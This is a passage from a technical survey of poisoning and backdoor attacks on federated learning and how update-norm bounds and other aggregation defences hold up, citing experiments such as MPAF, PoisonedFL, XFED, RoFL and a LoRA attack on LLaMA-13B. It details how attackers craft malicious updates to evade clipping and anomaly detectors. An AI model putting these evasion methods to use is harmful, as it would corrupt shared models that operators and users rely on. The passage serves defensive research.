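For example, suppose a model has two parameters, its error is $10x^2 + y^2$, and both parameters are currently 0.1. Two steps of reverse training with a learning rate of 0.1 move the model to about (0.9, 0.14). The change is (0.8, 0.04), almost all of it in $x$, because $x$ affects the error more. With a bound of 0.4, the attacker halves the change and sends (0.4, 0.02).

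Against other aggregation rules, the attacker also has to try a range of scaling factors and keep the one that moves the server's result furthest from the honest average. A norm bound makes this search unnecessary, because an attacker who knows $B$ scales its update to have norm $B$.

An attacker who can only poison data has less control over the update. In the attack that Shejwalkar and colleagues tested, compromised clients train normally on examples with false labels. Sometimes the false label is the one to which a substitute model gives the lowest probability. Training on more of these examples makes the update longer and more harmful, so the attacker adds noisy copies of them, up to 50,000 per client on CIFAR-10. Clipping removes the extra length but doesn't change the update's direction, which is still harmful.

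Some older attacks keep their updates ordinary in length to avoid detection. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) describes one called "a little is enough", in which the attacker calculates the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of the honest values for each coordinate $j$, then sends $\mu_j + z\sigma_j$ or $\mu_j - z\sigma_j$, with $z$ no larger than 1. If a model has a million coordinates, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.002, a typical honest update has length 2, and the attacker's update with $z = 0.5$ has length 1. The attacker's update is shorter, but all the attackers send the same vector, so their updates add up in full while the honest ones mostly cancel.

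The Min-Max attack moves away from the honest average in a harmful direction, as far as it can without being further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. If honest updates have length 2 and are at right angles, they are about 2.8 apart. A malicious update at right angles to all of them can then also be about 2 long. A related attack, Min-Sum, limits the sum of the squared distances instead of the largest distance. A norm bound near the honest lengths would leave such updates almost unchanged, so any protection has to come from honest clients outnumbering the attackers.

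### Tests with few compromised clients

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested these attacks on CIFAR-10, FEMNIST (handwritten letters and digits) and Purchase (shoppers' buying records, which the model sorts into 100 types).

| | FEMNIST | CIFAR-10 | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | 34,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Clients per round | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Rounds | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Average number of attackers per round if 1% are compromised | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

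The FEMNIST task had 34,000 clients, created by dividing each of 3,400 writers' data into ten unequal parts. Clients in all three tasks held different mixtures of classes, as they would in practice.

With norm bounding, model poisoning and data poisoning each lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings when up to 1% of clients were compromised. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider only 0.01% realistic for model poisoning and 0.1% for data poisoning. The number of clients per round made no noticeable difference. On CIFAR-10, some attacks did less damage when honest clients had more data.

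They also tested whether the small effects of poisoned updates add up over a longer run. With 0.1% of clients compromised, 5,000 rounds of the strongest model-poisoning attack reduced accuracy by less than 5 points under a norm bound. Multi-Krum and trimmed mean lost no accuracy in the same test. This is a disadvantage of the norm bound, but a modest one given that the test ran for ten times as many rounds as the FEMNIST model normally needed.

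When 10% of clients were compromised, the attacks did considerably more damage. Data poisoning, which had almost no effect at lower fractions, also reduced accuracy. More elaborate aggregation rules didn't reliably do better than norm bounding. Trimmed mean lost more accuracy than norm bounding on FEMNIST and about the same on CIFAR-10.

The effect of data poisoning also depends on how many false examples a client can use. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that a phone could process at most 100 times as much data as the average client holds. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, even poisoned datasets 1,000 times the average size had a negligible effect on accuracy when up to 1% of clients were compromised, with or without a norm bound. They therefore recommend limiting each client's dataset size as a simple defence against data poisoning.

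Lycklama and colleagues state that norm bounds prevent untargeted attacks in realistic conditions, but they rely mainly on this evaluation, so their statement adds little independent evidence.

### How much does the bound contribute?

To measure the benefit of a norm bound, we also need to know how much accuracy the model loses without one. Shejwalkar and colleagues give conflicting figures for this. For FEMNIST, their introduction reports that plain averaging loses 10 points to model poisoning at 0.01% and 2 points to data poisoning at 0.1%, but their results section reports losses of about 2 and about 5 points, respectively. The bound therefore prevents a loss of between one and ten points from model poisoning at the fraction they consider realistic.

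The introduction also gives accuracy losses of 3.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 9 points on Purchase for model poisoning by 0.01% of clients. But the CIFAR-10 experiment has 1,000 clients, and 0.01% of 1,000 is a tenth of a client, so it is unclear what that experiment represents.

Their measure of accuracy may hide much of the damage. They compare the best accuracy the model reaches in any round, with and without the attack. On FEMNIST, 0.01% of clients is about three, and the chance that the server picks at least one of them in 500 rounds is about 90%. Without a bound, the attacker multiplies its update by a huge number, such as $10^{20}$, so being picked once is enough to destroy the model. Most runs would therefore end with a useless model, but the comparison would still use the best accuracy from before the attacker was picked.

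Accuracy in the best round is a reasonable measure for an operator who tests every version of the model and keeps the best one, but it is misleading for one who uses the last version. For a similar reason, Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, object to the claim that plain averaging is safe. They argue that a compromised client picked near the end of training can ruin the final model.

Their objection doesn't apply when client updates have a norm bound, because a single client can then move the model only slightly in the last round. Against untargeted attacks, the bound mainly helps by replacing a small chance of total failure with gradual damage that honest clients' updates can counteract.

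### Fake clients that pull toward a bad model

Cao and Gong also argue that an attacker can run many simulated Android phones on one computer and enrol each of them as a client, without breaking into anyone's phone. These fake clients have no real training data and no access to honest clients' updates, but they receive the global model whenever the server picks them.

Their attack, MPAF, needs nothing else. The attacker chooses a bad model $w_{\text{bad}}$, for example one with random weights, and each fake client sends

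$$\Delta = \lambda\,(w_{\text{bad}} - w_t)$$

This update points from the current model towards the bad one. Cao and Gong set $\lambda$ to a million, so clipping always shortens the update unless the model has almost reached the bad one. With plain averaging and no bound, adding 1 fake client for every 100 real ones reduced the models to random guessing.

One experiment tested norm clipping on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, with 1,000 real clients and 100 fake ones (about 9% of the total), all taking part in every round. Without the attack or clipping, the model's accuracy was 85%. With the attack, the best accuracy at any clipping bound was 68%, at a bound of about 100. A tighter bound shortened more of the updates from fake clients but also more of those from real ones, so the model was much less accurate even without an attack.

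This is only indirect evidence about a norm bound, because the server applied trimmed mean after clipping. Cao and Gong omit the results for clipping followed by plain averaging because, they say, the model's accuracy under MPAF is consistently close to random guessing. It isn't clear whether they mean at every clipping bound.

A later test suggests that clipping with plain averaging can do better than that. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) tested MPAF against a plain norm bound on the same clothes dataset, with a larger share of fake clients. The model misclassified 44% of test images under attack and 16% without one. This is a large loss of accuracy, but random guessing would misclassify 90%.

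### Fake clients that keep the same direction

Xie and colleagues noticed that many untargeted attacks partly cancel their own effect, because an attack that recalculates its direction each round may increase a parameter in one round and decrease it in the next. In their test on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with trimmed mean as the defence, more than 35% of the coordinates in MPAF's malicious updates changed sign from one round to the next.

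Suppose an attacker pushes one parameter by 1 in each of 100 rounds. If the direction never changes, the pushes add up to 100. If each push has a 35% chance of reversing the direction of the previous one, they typically add up to about 14.

Their own attack, PoisonedFL, avoids this by using the same random direction in every round. At the start, the attacker randomly chooses whether to increase or decrease each parameter, and all its fake clients follow that choice throughout. Xie and colleagues found that moving a model far enough in a random direction makes it almost useless.

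The attacker adjusts only the sizes of the changes. It uses the last change to the global model to estimate which parameters honest clients are changing most, and makes larger changes to those. It also sets the length of its update in proportion to the length of that last global change.

Every round, the attacker checks whether the model has moved in the chosen direction over the last 50 rounds. In a model with a million parameters, about 500,000 would move that way by chance, and more than about 501,200 would do so only 1% of the time. If the number of parameters that moved that way is no higher than chance could explain, the attacker assumes that a defence is removing its updates and multiplies its scaling factor by 0.7.

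A server that only clips updates never discards them, so an attacker isn't penalized for exceeding the bound. If clients must prove that their updates meet the bound, the attacker can shorten its updates to fit. Secure aggregation doesn't hinder the PoisonedFL attack either, because it uses only the global models, not other clients' updates.

Xie and colleagues tested these attacks with 1,200 real clients and 240 fake ones, so about 17% of all clients were fake. The server picked 10% of clients per round. Under a norm bound, the models made the following percentages of errors:

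| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Purchase | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 16% | 8% | 35% |
| A little is enough | 2% | 16% | 9% | 36% |
| Min-Max | 7% | 28% | 18% | 63% |
| MPAF | 31% | 44% | 26% | 90% |
| PoisonedFL | 90% | 86% | 71% | 90% |

Random guessing gives 90% errors on the three image tasks and 99% on Purchase. On FEMNIST, PoisonedFL raised the errors from 26% to 96%.

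"A little is enough" and Min-Max did less damage than PoisonedFL, even though Xie and colleagues let them use all the honest updates, which a real attacker couldn't see. Other defences also failed against PoisonedFL. On MNIST, for example, the error rate was 75% with Multi-Krum and 89% with trimmed mean, so the attack doesn't rely on a weakness unique to norm bounds.

### Why a constant direction does more damage

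Like Neurotoxin, PoisonedFL may benefit from changing weights that honest training corrects slowly. The direction that does the most harm in a single round can be one that honest training corrects quickly. In the example with the error $10x^2 + y^2$, projected gradient ascent mostly changes $x$, because that raises the error more in the short run. But honest training corrects $x$ ten times as fast as $y$, so pushing $y$ by a fixed amount every round would eventually raise the error ten times as much as pushing $x$ by the same amount.

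PoisonedFL changes all parameters, including many that honest training probably corrects slowly. This may explain why it does more damage over a long training run than attacks that choose the most harmful direction for a single round. The attacker must take part often to keep this advantage, because long gaps give honest training time to undo even the changes it corrects slowly.

Attackers who control a large share of the clients in a round can also outweigh the honest clients directly. In tests by Xie and colleagues, each round had 144 clients, about 24 of them fake. If all the updates were equally long and the honest ones were perpendicular to each other, the sum of the identical fake updates would be about twice as long as the sum of the honest ones. With only 1% of clients fake, it would be about an eighth as long on average.

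### Attackers who never communicate

Most model-poisoning attacks require the compromised clients to coordinate, which makes a large attack harder to run and easier to detect. Mouri and colleagues remove this requirement in *XFED*, published in April 2026. Their attack could spread as ordinary malware, with each infected device working alone.

Each compromised client trains normally, then adds a vector that points in the opposite direction to its result. To set the length of that vector, the client takes the median change in each global model parameter over the last eight rounds and adds four times the typical deviation from that median. These sums form a second vector, and the client gives the added vector the same length. The aim is to do as much harm as possible while staying within the normal variation between clients.

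Suppose a client's honest update has length 2 and the client adds an opposite vector of length 3. The result has length 1 and points in the opposite direction to the honest update. It is also shorter, so it passes any norm bound that the honest update would pass.

The formulas in *XFED* allow another reading, because they define what a client sends as its whole local model, not its difference from the global model. On this reading, the added vector pulls all the weights towards zero. The attackers would push in almost the same direction without communicating, because their local models all start from the same global model. This could explain much of the attack's strength. However, the vector would no longer cancel part of the client's honest update, so the poisoned update could be longer than an honest one.

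The closest defence to a plain norm bound that Mouri and colleagues tested is Clipped-Clustering, which shortens updates that are too long, sorts all the updates into two groups by similarity, and averages only the larger group. With 20% of clients compromised, the attack reduced accuracy by 80 percentage points from 94% on MNIST, and by 63 points from 81% on CIFAR-10. The grouping step can discard honest updates, so a server that only clips might do better or worse.

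Their results for plain averaging may be more informative. With no defence, the attack lowered accuracy on MNIST by 81 points. If the malicious updates were no larger in norm than honest ones, a norm bound would have left them unchanged and probably prevented little of this loss. But we don't know the malicious updates' norms, so we can't tell how much a tight bound would have shrunk them.

PoisonedFL did badly in some of these experiments. Under Clipped-Clustering on MNIST, it lowered accuracy by only about 6 points. Mouri and colleagues attribute its uneven results to its sensitivity to parameter choices, and find that it works better in large federations where the server picks a few clients per round. An attack that works best against one defence and in one kind of federation may therefore be much weaker against other defences or in other federations.

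### Attackers' numbers or stronger attacks?

Both explain part of the disagreement, but for large deployments the number of attackers matters more. Shejwalkar and colleagues claim that norm bounds work with 1% of clients compromised or fewer. The strongest results against them assume between 9% and 20%:

| Test | Compromised fraction | Defence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shejwalkar and colleagues | Up to 1% | Norm bound | Less than 1 point lost in most settings |
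| Shejwalkar and colleagues, 5,000 rounds | 0.1% | Norm bound | Less than 5 points lost |
| Cao and Gong, Fashion-MNIST | 9% | Clipping, then trimmed mean | 17 points lost at the best bound |
| Xie and colleagues, MNIST | 17% | Norm bound | 88 points lost |
| Mouri and colleagues, MNIST | 20% | Clipped-Clustering | 80 points lost |

Mouri and colleagues explicitly reject the conclusion that plain averaging is enough to protect real systems. But they did not test attacks with fewer than 1% of clients compromised, and their results depend heavily on that percentage. In a test with 10,000 clients and a defence called SignGuard, which filters updates by the signs of their coordinates, the attack lowered accuracy by 22 points with 5% of clients compromised and by 73 points with 20%.

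When attackers are numerous, the damage still depends heavily on which attack they use. With attackers making up 17% of clients and the same norm bound in place, Min-Max raised the error rate on MNIST to 7%, while PoisonedFL raised it to 90%. A defence that seems adequate against older attacks at that fraction may therefore fail against a newer one.

The effect of the newer attacks is less clear when the fraction of malicious clients is small. Xie and colleagues tested PoisonedFL on CIFAR-10 with between 1 and 20 fake clients per 100 real ones, and it did more damage as the number grew. That range doesn't include 0.1% or 0.01%. The 5,000-round test by Shejwalkar and colleagues does use 0.1%, but it predates PoisonedFL, and an attack that kept a constant direction might have lowered accuracy by more than 5 points.

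The limit on the attackers' total contribution is somewhat reassuring. With 0.1% of clients compromised and a server learning rate of 1, attackers can add at most about five times the bound over 5,000 rounds. The fake clients in the tests by Xie and colleagues could add that much in 30 rounds, which left honest clients far less time to undo it. With 0.01% compromised, attackers would need 50,000 rounds to add as much. Running PoisonedFL at 0.1% over several thousand rounds would test this reasoning.

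The evidence is much less reassuring for small federations and for services where anyone can enrol fake clients. One compromised hospital among ten makes up 10% of the clients in every round, and at that share even the older attacks did considerable damage under a norm bound. The hospitals would probably notice if their model fell to random guessing, and could go back to an earlier version, but training would fail again until they removed the attacker. A drop of a few percentage points in accuracy would be harder to notice, because they might not reliably know how accurate the model should have been.

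## How should the bound be set when clients' data differ?

The best-tested method ties the bound to the lengths of clients' current updates, for example at 1.5 times the median. In experiments where clients' data differed mildly, this stopped backdoors on common inputs without slowing training. The more the data differ, the harder it is to find a bound that suits every client. A client with many examples takes more training steps, and a client with unusual examples has larger errors to correct, so both tend to send long updates. A bound loose enough for them also lets an attacker send equally long updates, while a bound near the typical length cuts their contribution more than other clients'.

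Suppose ten honest updates have lengths 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 2.0 and 4.0. An attacker, the eleventh client, sends the longest update the bound allows, and the server takes a plain average.

| | Bound of 0.5 | Bound of 1.5 | Bound of 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest clients that have to clip | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | None |
| Honest length left after clipping | 37% | 78% | 100% |
| Part of the longest honest update left | 13% | 38% | 100% |
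| Most the attacker can move the model | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Attacker's share of the combined length of all updates | 9% | 13% | 23% |

Tightening the bound from 4.0 to 1.5 nearly halves the attacker's share and affects only two honest clients. Tightening it again to 0.5 cuts the attacker's reach to a third, but it also shrinks most honest updates, so the attacker's share only falls from 13% to 9%, or one client in eleven. Training also slows down. The server could triple its learning rate to compensate, but the attacker's reach would then return to 0.14.

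### Bounds that worked in RoFL

Lycklama and colleagues looked for workable bounds when one attacker takes part in every round and tries to plant a backdoor on common inputs. In the table, $r$ is the server's multiplier for the median length.

| | Federated-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| L2 bound that slowed training | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| L2 bound that stopped the backdoor | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| L2 bound that was too loose | 10 | 30 |
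| $r$ that stopped the backdoor | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| $r$ that was too loose | 15 | 15 |
| L-infinity bound that stopped the backdoor | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The values are far apart, so the exact limits could lie anywhere between them. The static and median-based results roughly agree. Going by the median lengths in the runs with $r = 1.5$, the static bounds that worked were about two to six times the median, and those that failed were at least 16 times the median. This comparison assumes that honest updates had similar lengths in both sets of runs. On these tasks, at least, the operator doesn't need to set the bound very precisely.

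The L-infinity bound had little effect on honest clients on the digits data. In an honest update that Lycklama and colleagues examined, only about 390 of the 44,426 coordinates (0.87%) exceeded 0.01.

A bound tight enough to limit backdoors also limited untargeted attacks in the same setup. Over 500 rounds of projected gradient ascent, accuracy fell by less than 6% when $r$ was below 15, and the attack became effective only at about $r = 30$.

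These results come from clients with fairly similar data. Researchers often make clients' data differ by drawing each client's mixture of classes from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, most clients have images from only a few classes, while larger values give more even mixtures. Lycklama and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.9$ for CIFAR-10, so those clients' data differed only mildly. In their digit experiments, each client had a different writer's digits, but probably had most of the ten digits. So we don't know whether $r = 1.5$ would work as well when clients' data are very different.

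### Why a fixed bound goes out of date

Honest updates typically become shorter as the model converges, so a fixed bound becomes looser in effect. If the median length falls from 0.5 to 0.2, a bound of 1.0 goes from twice the median to five times it. The attacker can therefore send larger updates relative to honest ones late in training, and backdoors inserted then also tend to last longer.

Update lengths don't fall in every task, however. In *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping*, Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues (2019) tracked them on six federated tasks with 100 clients per round. They were studying a privacy method in which a server limits each client's influence and then adds noise in proportion to the limit. For each task, they recorded the lowest 10th percentile and the highest 90th percentile of lengths during training.

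| Task | Lowest 10th percentile | Highest 90th percentile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images | 0.75 | 2.2 | 3 |
| Handwritten characters, recognition | 0.28 | 0.85 | 3 |
| Handwritten characters, autoencoder | 0.22 | 0.95 | 4 |
| Stack Overflow, next word | 0.30 | 1.6 | 5 |
| Stack Overflow, logistic regression | 16 | 135 | 8 |
| Shakespeare text | 0.25 | 3.6 | 14 |

The ratios combine differences between clients with changes over time, so they don't show how far apart the lengths were in any one round. The lengths range from 0.22 to 135 across tasks, so an operator can't copy a bound from another task. *On the Convergence of DP-SGD with Adaptive Clipping* (2024) points out that the lengths changed differently in each task, rising in some and falling in others. A schedule that only lowers the bound over time would therefore be wrong for some tasks, and measuring the lengths during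 training is safer.

### What if clients lie about their lengths?

Secure aggregation hides the lengths of clients' updates, so Lycklama and colleagues suggest that clients report them, and argue that a single length reveals little about a client's data. They see no need to verify the reports, because the median tolerates false ones if fewer than half of the clients send them. Cryptographic methods can also approximate the median without revealing individual lengths.

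The ten honest lengths in the example have a median of 1.0. If one attacker joins and reports a length of a million, the mean jumps to about 91,000, but the median is still 1.0. The median is the middle value of the sorted list, so each extra false report moves it only half a place along the honest lengths. It rises to 1.3 with four attackers and to 4.0, the longest honest length, with nine. The attackers can make the median as large as they like only when a tenth joins them, making half of the reports false.

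A large minority can still loosen the bound considerably. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clients in a round report huge lengths, the median moves to roughly this quantile of the honest lengths:

$$\frac{1}{2(1-\varepsilon)}$$

If 10% of clients report inflated lengths, the median the server computes is the 56th percentile of honest lengths instead of the 50th, and if 40% do, it is the 83rd. This helps the attackers more when honest lengths vary more. If the honest lengths are nearly equal, the 83rd percentile is hardly larger than the median. In the example, nine clients reporting inflated lengths raise a bound of 1.5 times the median from 1.5 to 6.0. Attackers who want to slow training can report zeros instead, and four of them would lower the median from 1.0 to 0.85.

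In RoFL's second option, the server trains on public data and uses the length of the resulting update as a guide. Clients can't influence this estimate, but it could be badly wrong if their data don't resemble the public data.

### Following a quantile with one bit per client

Andrew and colleagues' method requires even less information. The operator chooses a target quantile $\gamma$, for example 0.5 for the median. Each client reports one bit, which is 1 if its update was within the current bound before clipping and 0 if it was too long. If $\bar b$ is the fraction of ones, the server changes the bound for the next round to

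$$B \;\leftarrow\; B\,\exp\!\big(-0.2\,(\bar b - \gamma)\big)$$

If the target is the median update norm and 70 of 100 clients report updates within a bound of 1.0, the bound falls to 0.96. If every update exceeds the bound, it rises by about 10.5% per round and grows tenfold in 23 rounds, so a poor starting value isn't a serious problem.

The server needs only the sum of the bits, which secure aggregation can provide. Andrew and colleagues also add random noise to this sum so that it reveals little about any one client. With 100 clients, they recommend a standard deviation of 5.

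On five of the six tasks, clipping to the median worked about as well as the best fixed bound chosen in hindsight. On character recognition, for example, accuracy was 85.0% with the median and 84.8% with the best fixed bound. The exception was logistic regression on Stack Overflow, where the median scored 51.5 and the best fixed bound scored 56.1. The best fixed bound there was 16, the tightest tested, and the next tightest, 27.3, did much worse.

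Lycklama and colleagues rejected the plain median, or $r = 1$, because it would discard half of the updates and drastically slow training. That objection is good if the server rejects long updates, but Lycklama and colleagues assume that honest clients clip them. Andrew and colleagues found that clipping to the median did little harm on most tasks, though they retuned the server's learning rate for each bound, trying values up to ten times the original. A higher rate also increases the effect of attackers' updates, and Andrew and colleagues tested no attackers.

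Attackers can lie about the bit too, by always reporting that their updates were too long. The bound then settles where a fraction $\gamma/(1-\varepsilon)$ of honest updates are within it. For the median, this is the same shift as before, but a high quantile is much more fragile. If the target is 0.9, attackers who make up 10% of each round push the bound up to the longest honest length, and a larger share makes it grow without limit. An operator who wants a bound above the median should therefore multiply the median by $r$ instead of aiming for a high quantile. Proofs that the bits are true wouldn't solve this, because an attacker can easily create an update that really is too long before clipping.

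The one-bit method has an advantage over recalculating the median each round when the server happens to pick many attackers at once. With the median as its target, a single round can change the bound by only about 10%, whereas attackers who make up half of a round can set a recalculated median to any value.

### Adaptive robust clipping

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, set the bound according to the number of attackers that the server wants to tolerate. (This is the paper also titled *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning*.) Their server needs the length of every client's gradient and an assumed maximum number of attackers, $f$. Among $n$ clients, it clips the longest

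$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{2f(n-f)}{n} \right\rfloor$$

gradients to the length of the next longest. If two attackers with gradients of length 100 join the ten honest clients in the example, then $n = 12$, $f = 2$ and $k = 3$. The server clips both attackers and the longest honest client to 2.0, the length of the fourth-longest gradient.

If there are at most $f$ attackers and they are a minority, $k$ is at least $f$, so the bound can never exceed the longest honest length. This would also hold if clients reported their own lengths, so the rule could in principle work under secure aggregation.

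Allouah and colleagues prove that this adaptive bound keeps a robustness property that a fixed bound lacks. The property limits the error of the server's result to a multiple of the spread among honest gradients. If all honest gradients are identical, the spread is zero, so the server must return exactly that gradient. The server cannot do this if a fixed bound is smaller than the gradient's norm.

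The adaptive rule helped most when clients' data differed strongly. In one test on MNIST digits with ten honest clients and one attacker, two robust aggregation rules fell below 65% accuracy at $\alpha = 0.1$ under the worst of five attacks, but with adaptive clipping their accuracy was just under 98%. On CIFAR-10, with one attacker among 17 clients and $\alpha = 0.075$, adaptive clipping raised the geometric median's accuracy from 16% to 60%. A fixed bound was less reliable. In a test with three attackers and clients whose data differed greatly, a bound of 2 worked when the attackers reversed their gradients but failed completely when they used false labels.

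Those gains came from clipping before a robust aggregation rule, so they may not hold for a plain average. The clipping rule could also be too loose for large deployments. With 1,000 clients in a round and $f = 1$, it clips only the longest update. If the second-longest honest update is 15 times the median, the bound is as loose as the one that failed to stop backdoors in RoFL.

### What clipping does to a minority

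When the same clients have long updates in every round, clipping slows training and can also change the final model.

Suppose a model has one parameter, and each client's update moves it halfway to the value that best fits that client's data. The best value is 0 for eight clients and 10 for the other two. Without clipping, the parameter settles at 2, the average. With a fixed bound of 1, the two unusual clients' updates are clipped to 1 each, and the parameter settles at 0.5.

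A median-based bound reduces the influence of the two unusual clients even more. The median length is that of the eight similar clients' updates, which become shorter as the parameter approaches 0, so the bound shrinks too. With $r = 1.5$, the parameter falls by a quarter in every round until it reaches 0, and the two unusual clients have no influence on the final model. To prevent this, $r$ would have to be more than 4.

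The effect should be weaker in practice, because clients train on random batches of data and so their updates don't shrink to zero. But the bias can persist. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) gives an example in which clipping gradients at a fixed quantile leaves an error that never vanishes, and considers a schedule that gradually changes how many gradients are clipped. Clipping fewer gradients over time would reduce the bias, but it would also let larger malicious updates through towards the end of training.

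Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found in *Understanding Clipping for Federated Learning* that federated averaging with clipping can work surprisingly well even when clients' data differ substantially. They attribute this partly to clients' updates becoming similar in several popular kinds of neural network. They also show that the bias from clipping depends on how the updates are distributed, so an operator can't assume it will be small for a new task.

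Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect this harm. If 2% of clients have unusual data and the model becomes 20 points less accurate for them, average accuracy falls by only 0.4 points. Neither Lycklama and colleagues nor Andrew and colleagues give separate results for the clients that clipped their updates most. An operator could get such results by having each client test the model on its own data, then using secure aggregation to add up the scores separately for clients with updates above and below the bound.

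Updates differ in length partly because clients have different amounts of data. The operator can reduce this part of the difference by limiting the number of training steps each client takes per round. Clients with unusual data would still have longer updates, but the bound would no longer also have to account for clients whose updates are long only because they have more examples.

### Do differing data help the attacker?

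Experiments disagree on whether backdoors are more or less successful when clients' data differ. Zawad, Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Curse or Redemption?*, varied how many classes each client had and found that backdoors became less successful and less predictable as clients' data grew more different. They suggest that a model trained on a client's lopsided dataset learns that dataset's features so strongly that they drown out the trigger. *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (2025) reports that backdoors on CIFAR-10 were on average 4.86% more successful at $\alpha = 0.5$ than when all clients had the same kind of data.

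Half of the clients in each round of the first experiment were malicious, which is an unusually large share. Zawad and colleagues also found that attackers could recover much of the lost effect. The attack became far more effective, with the same number of poisoned examples or fewer, when compromised clients saved those examples for the last batches of local training. Giving compromised clients a mixture of data close to the overall one also helped the attack. A norm check wouldn't directly prevent either change, since both concern the choice and order of training examples.

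With fewer attackers, the differences may be small. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) compared attacks with 0.1% and 1% of 5,600 clients compromised, for $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 100. The results of two existing attacks changed only modestly between the two fractions at any $\alpha$.

Newer attacks can use the differences between clients. In *DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a single compromised client trained several copies of the global model on different parts of its data and with different learning rates, to imitate a varied group of clients. The attacker then designed a trigger that worked on all the copies. The tests covered 12 defences and both mild and extreme differences in data. Although the server picked this client only about five times in 50 rounds, the backdoor succeeded 70% to 100% of the time in most tests.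 That range combines all the defences, so we can't tell from it how well a norm bound worked.

Defences that look for unusual updates have more trouble when honest updates are also unusual. *FedBAP* (2025) found that most of the defences it compared became much worse at stopping backdoors as clients' data diverged. *Defending the Edge* (2025) reports the same problem with its own defence. The average backdoor success rate rose from 1.9% at $\alpha = 0.2$ to 7.6% at $\alpha = 0.1$, where clients' data differ more. In *Bypassing Krum* (2026), a backdoor got past Krum under both mild and strong differences, working on at least 98% of inputs at $\alpha = 0.7$, $0.5$ and $0.3$.

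A norm bound doesn't have to identify attackers, so these failures don't apply to it directly. Differing data still weaken it. The lengths of honest updates vary more, so the operator must choose between a looser bound and more clipping. Honest updates also cancel each other more, which increases the attacker's share of the sum. Repeating the RoFL tests with $\alpha = 0.1$ could show whether any value of $r$ still stops the backdoor without slowing training.

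Clients could also try to make their updates more alike before clipping. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to each client's training that keeps its internal representation of an input close to the global model's. The aim is to make honest updates more consistent in direction and length. Clients can do this part under secure aggregation, but the rest of the method requires the server to see individual updates. The method also uses each client's previous local model, and a phone that takes part only once doesn't have one.

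### Bounds for low-rank adapters

Large language models raise a further problem, because clients often send small matrices instead of an ordinary update. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and trains only two thin matrices, $U$ and $V$, whose product $UV$ is added to a weight matrix. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix and a rank of 8, a client sends about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

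In many federated systems, the server checks and averages $U$ and $V$ separately. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security*, designed an attack on such systems that keeps each matrix similar to honest ones but makes their product harmful. On the language model LLaMA-13B, the attack lowered a measure of overlap with reference texts from 0.83 to 0.71, while the answers remained fluent. Standard anomaly detectors did not flag it.

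A norm limit on each matrix can allow a large product and reject a small one. Suppose each matrix is a single number and the limit is 10. The pair (10, 10) passes with a product of 100, while the pair (20, 0.01) fails even though its product is only 0.2.

The separate limits still provide some protection, because the L2 norm of a product is never larger than the product of the two norms. Let $U$ and $V$ be the averages that the server would get if the attacker sent no changes, and let $\Delta U$ and $\Delta V$ be what the attacker adds to them. The effective weights then change by

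$$(U+\Delta U)(V+\Delta V) - UV \;=\; U\,\Delta V + \Delta U\,V + \Delta U\,\Delta V$$

With 30 clients and a bound of 3 on the change to each matrix, one attacker can shift each average by up to 0.1. If $U$ and $V$ both have norm 1, the effective weights move by at most 0.21. If both have norm 10, they can move by up to 2.01. A fixed bound therefore allows larger changes to the effective weights as the adapters grow, so the server should tighten it to keep the same protection. It can do this under secure aggregation because it knows the current averages.

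Checking only the product of each client's matrices would be worse if the server still averages the matrices separately. Suppose one client sends (100, 0) and another sends (0, 100). Both products are zero, so both clients pass, but the averages are 50 and 50, and their product is 2,500. A limit on the product gives the usual guarantee only if the server averages the products themselves, and clients would then have to send all 16.8 million numbers.

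A simpler option is to fix $U$ for all clients and train only $V$. An attacker can then change the effective weights by at most the norm of $U$ times the norm of its change to $V$. Since $U$ never changes, a fixed bound on the update to $V$ keeps this limit the same throughout training. However, the model can learn less than it could if both matrices were trained.

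## Would a more elaborate check protect better?

More elaborate checks stop some backdoors that get past a norm bound, but many of these checks fail once the attacker adapts. A norm bound limits only the length of an update, while other defences also constrain its direction, the coordinates it can change, or how far it differs from other clients' updates.

All the experiments in this section ran in plaintext, so the server could read every client's update. The results apply to secure aggregation only where a protocol can run the same defence on updates the server cannot read.

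### A benchmark of 17 defences

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested 15 attacks against 17 defences, including plain norm clipping. Seven of the attacks were targeted, among them pixel triggers, model replacement, edge-case backdoors and Neurotoxin. The table gives the average success rate of those seven and the model's normal accuracy on CIFAR-10 during the attacks.

| Defence | What the server does | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
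|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Averages all updates | 76.7% | 57.9% | 64.2% |
| Norm clipping | Shortens long updates | 75.6% | 54.5% | 70.8% |
| FLTrust | Compares directions with a trusted update | 18.8% | 46.3% | 71.3% |
| Median | Takes the middle value of each coordinate | 42.4% | 54.5% | 73.7% |
| Trimmed mean | Drops extreme values of each coordinate | 69.2% | 62.2% | 69.8% |
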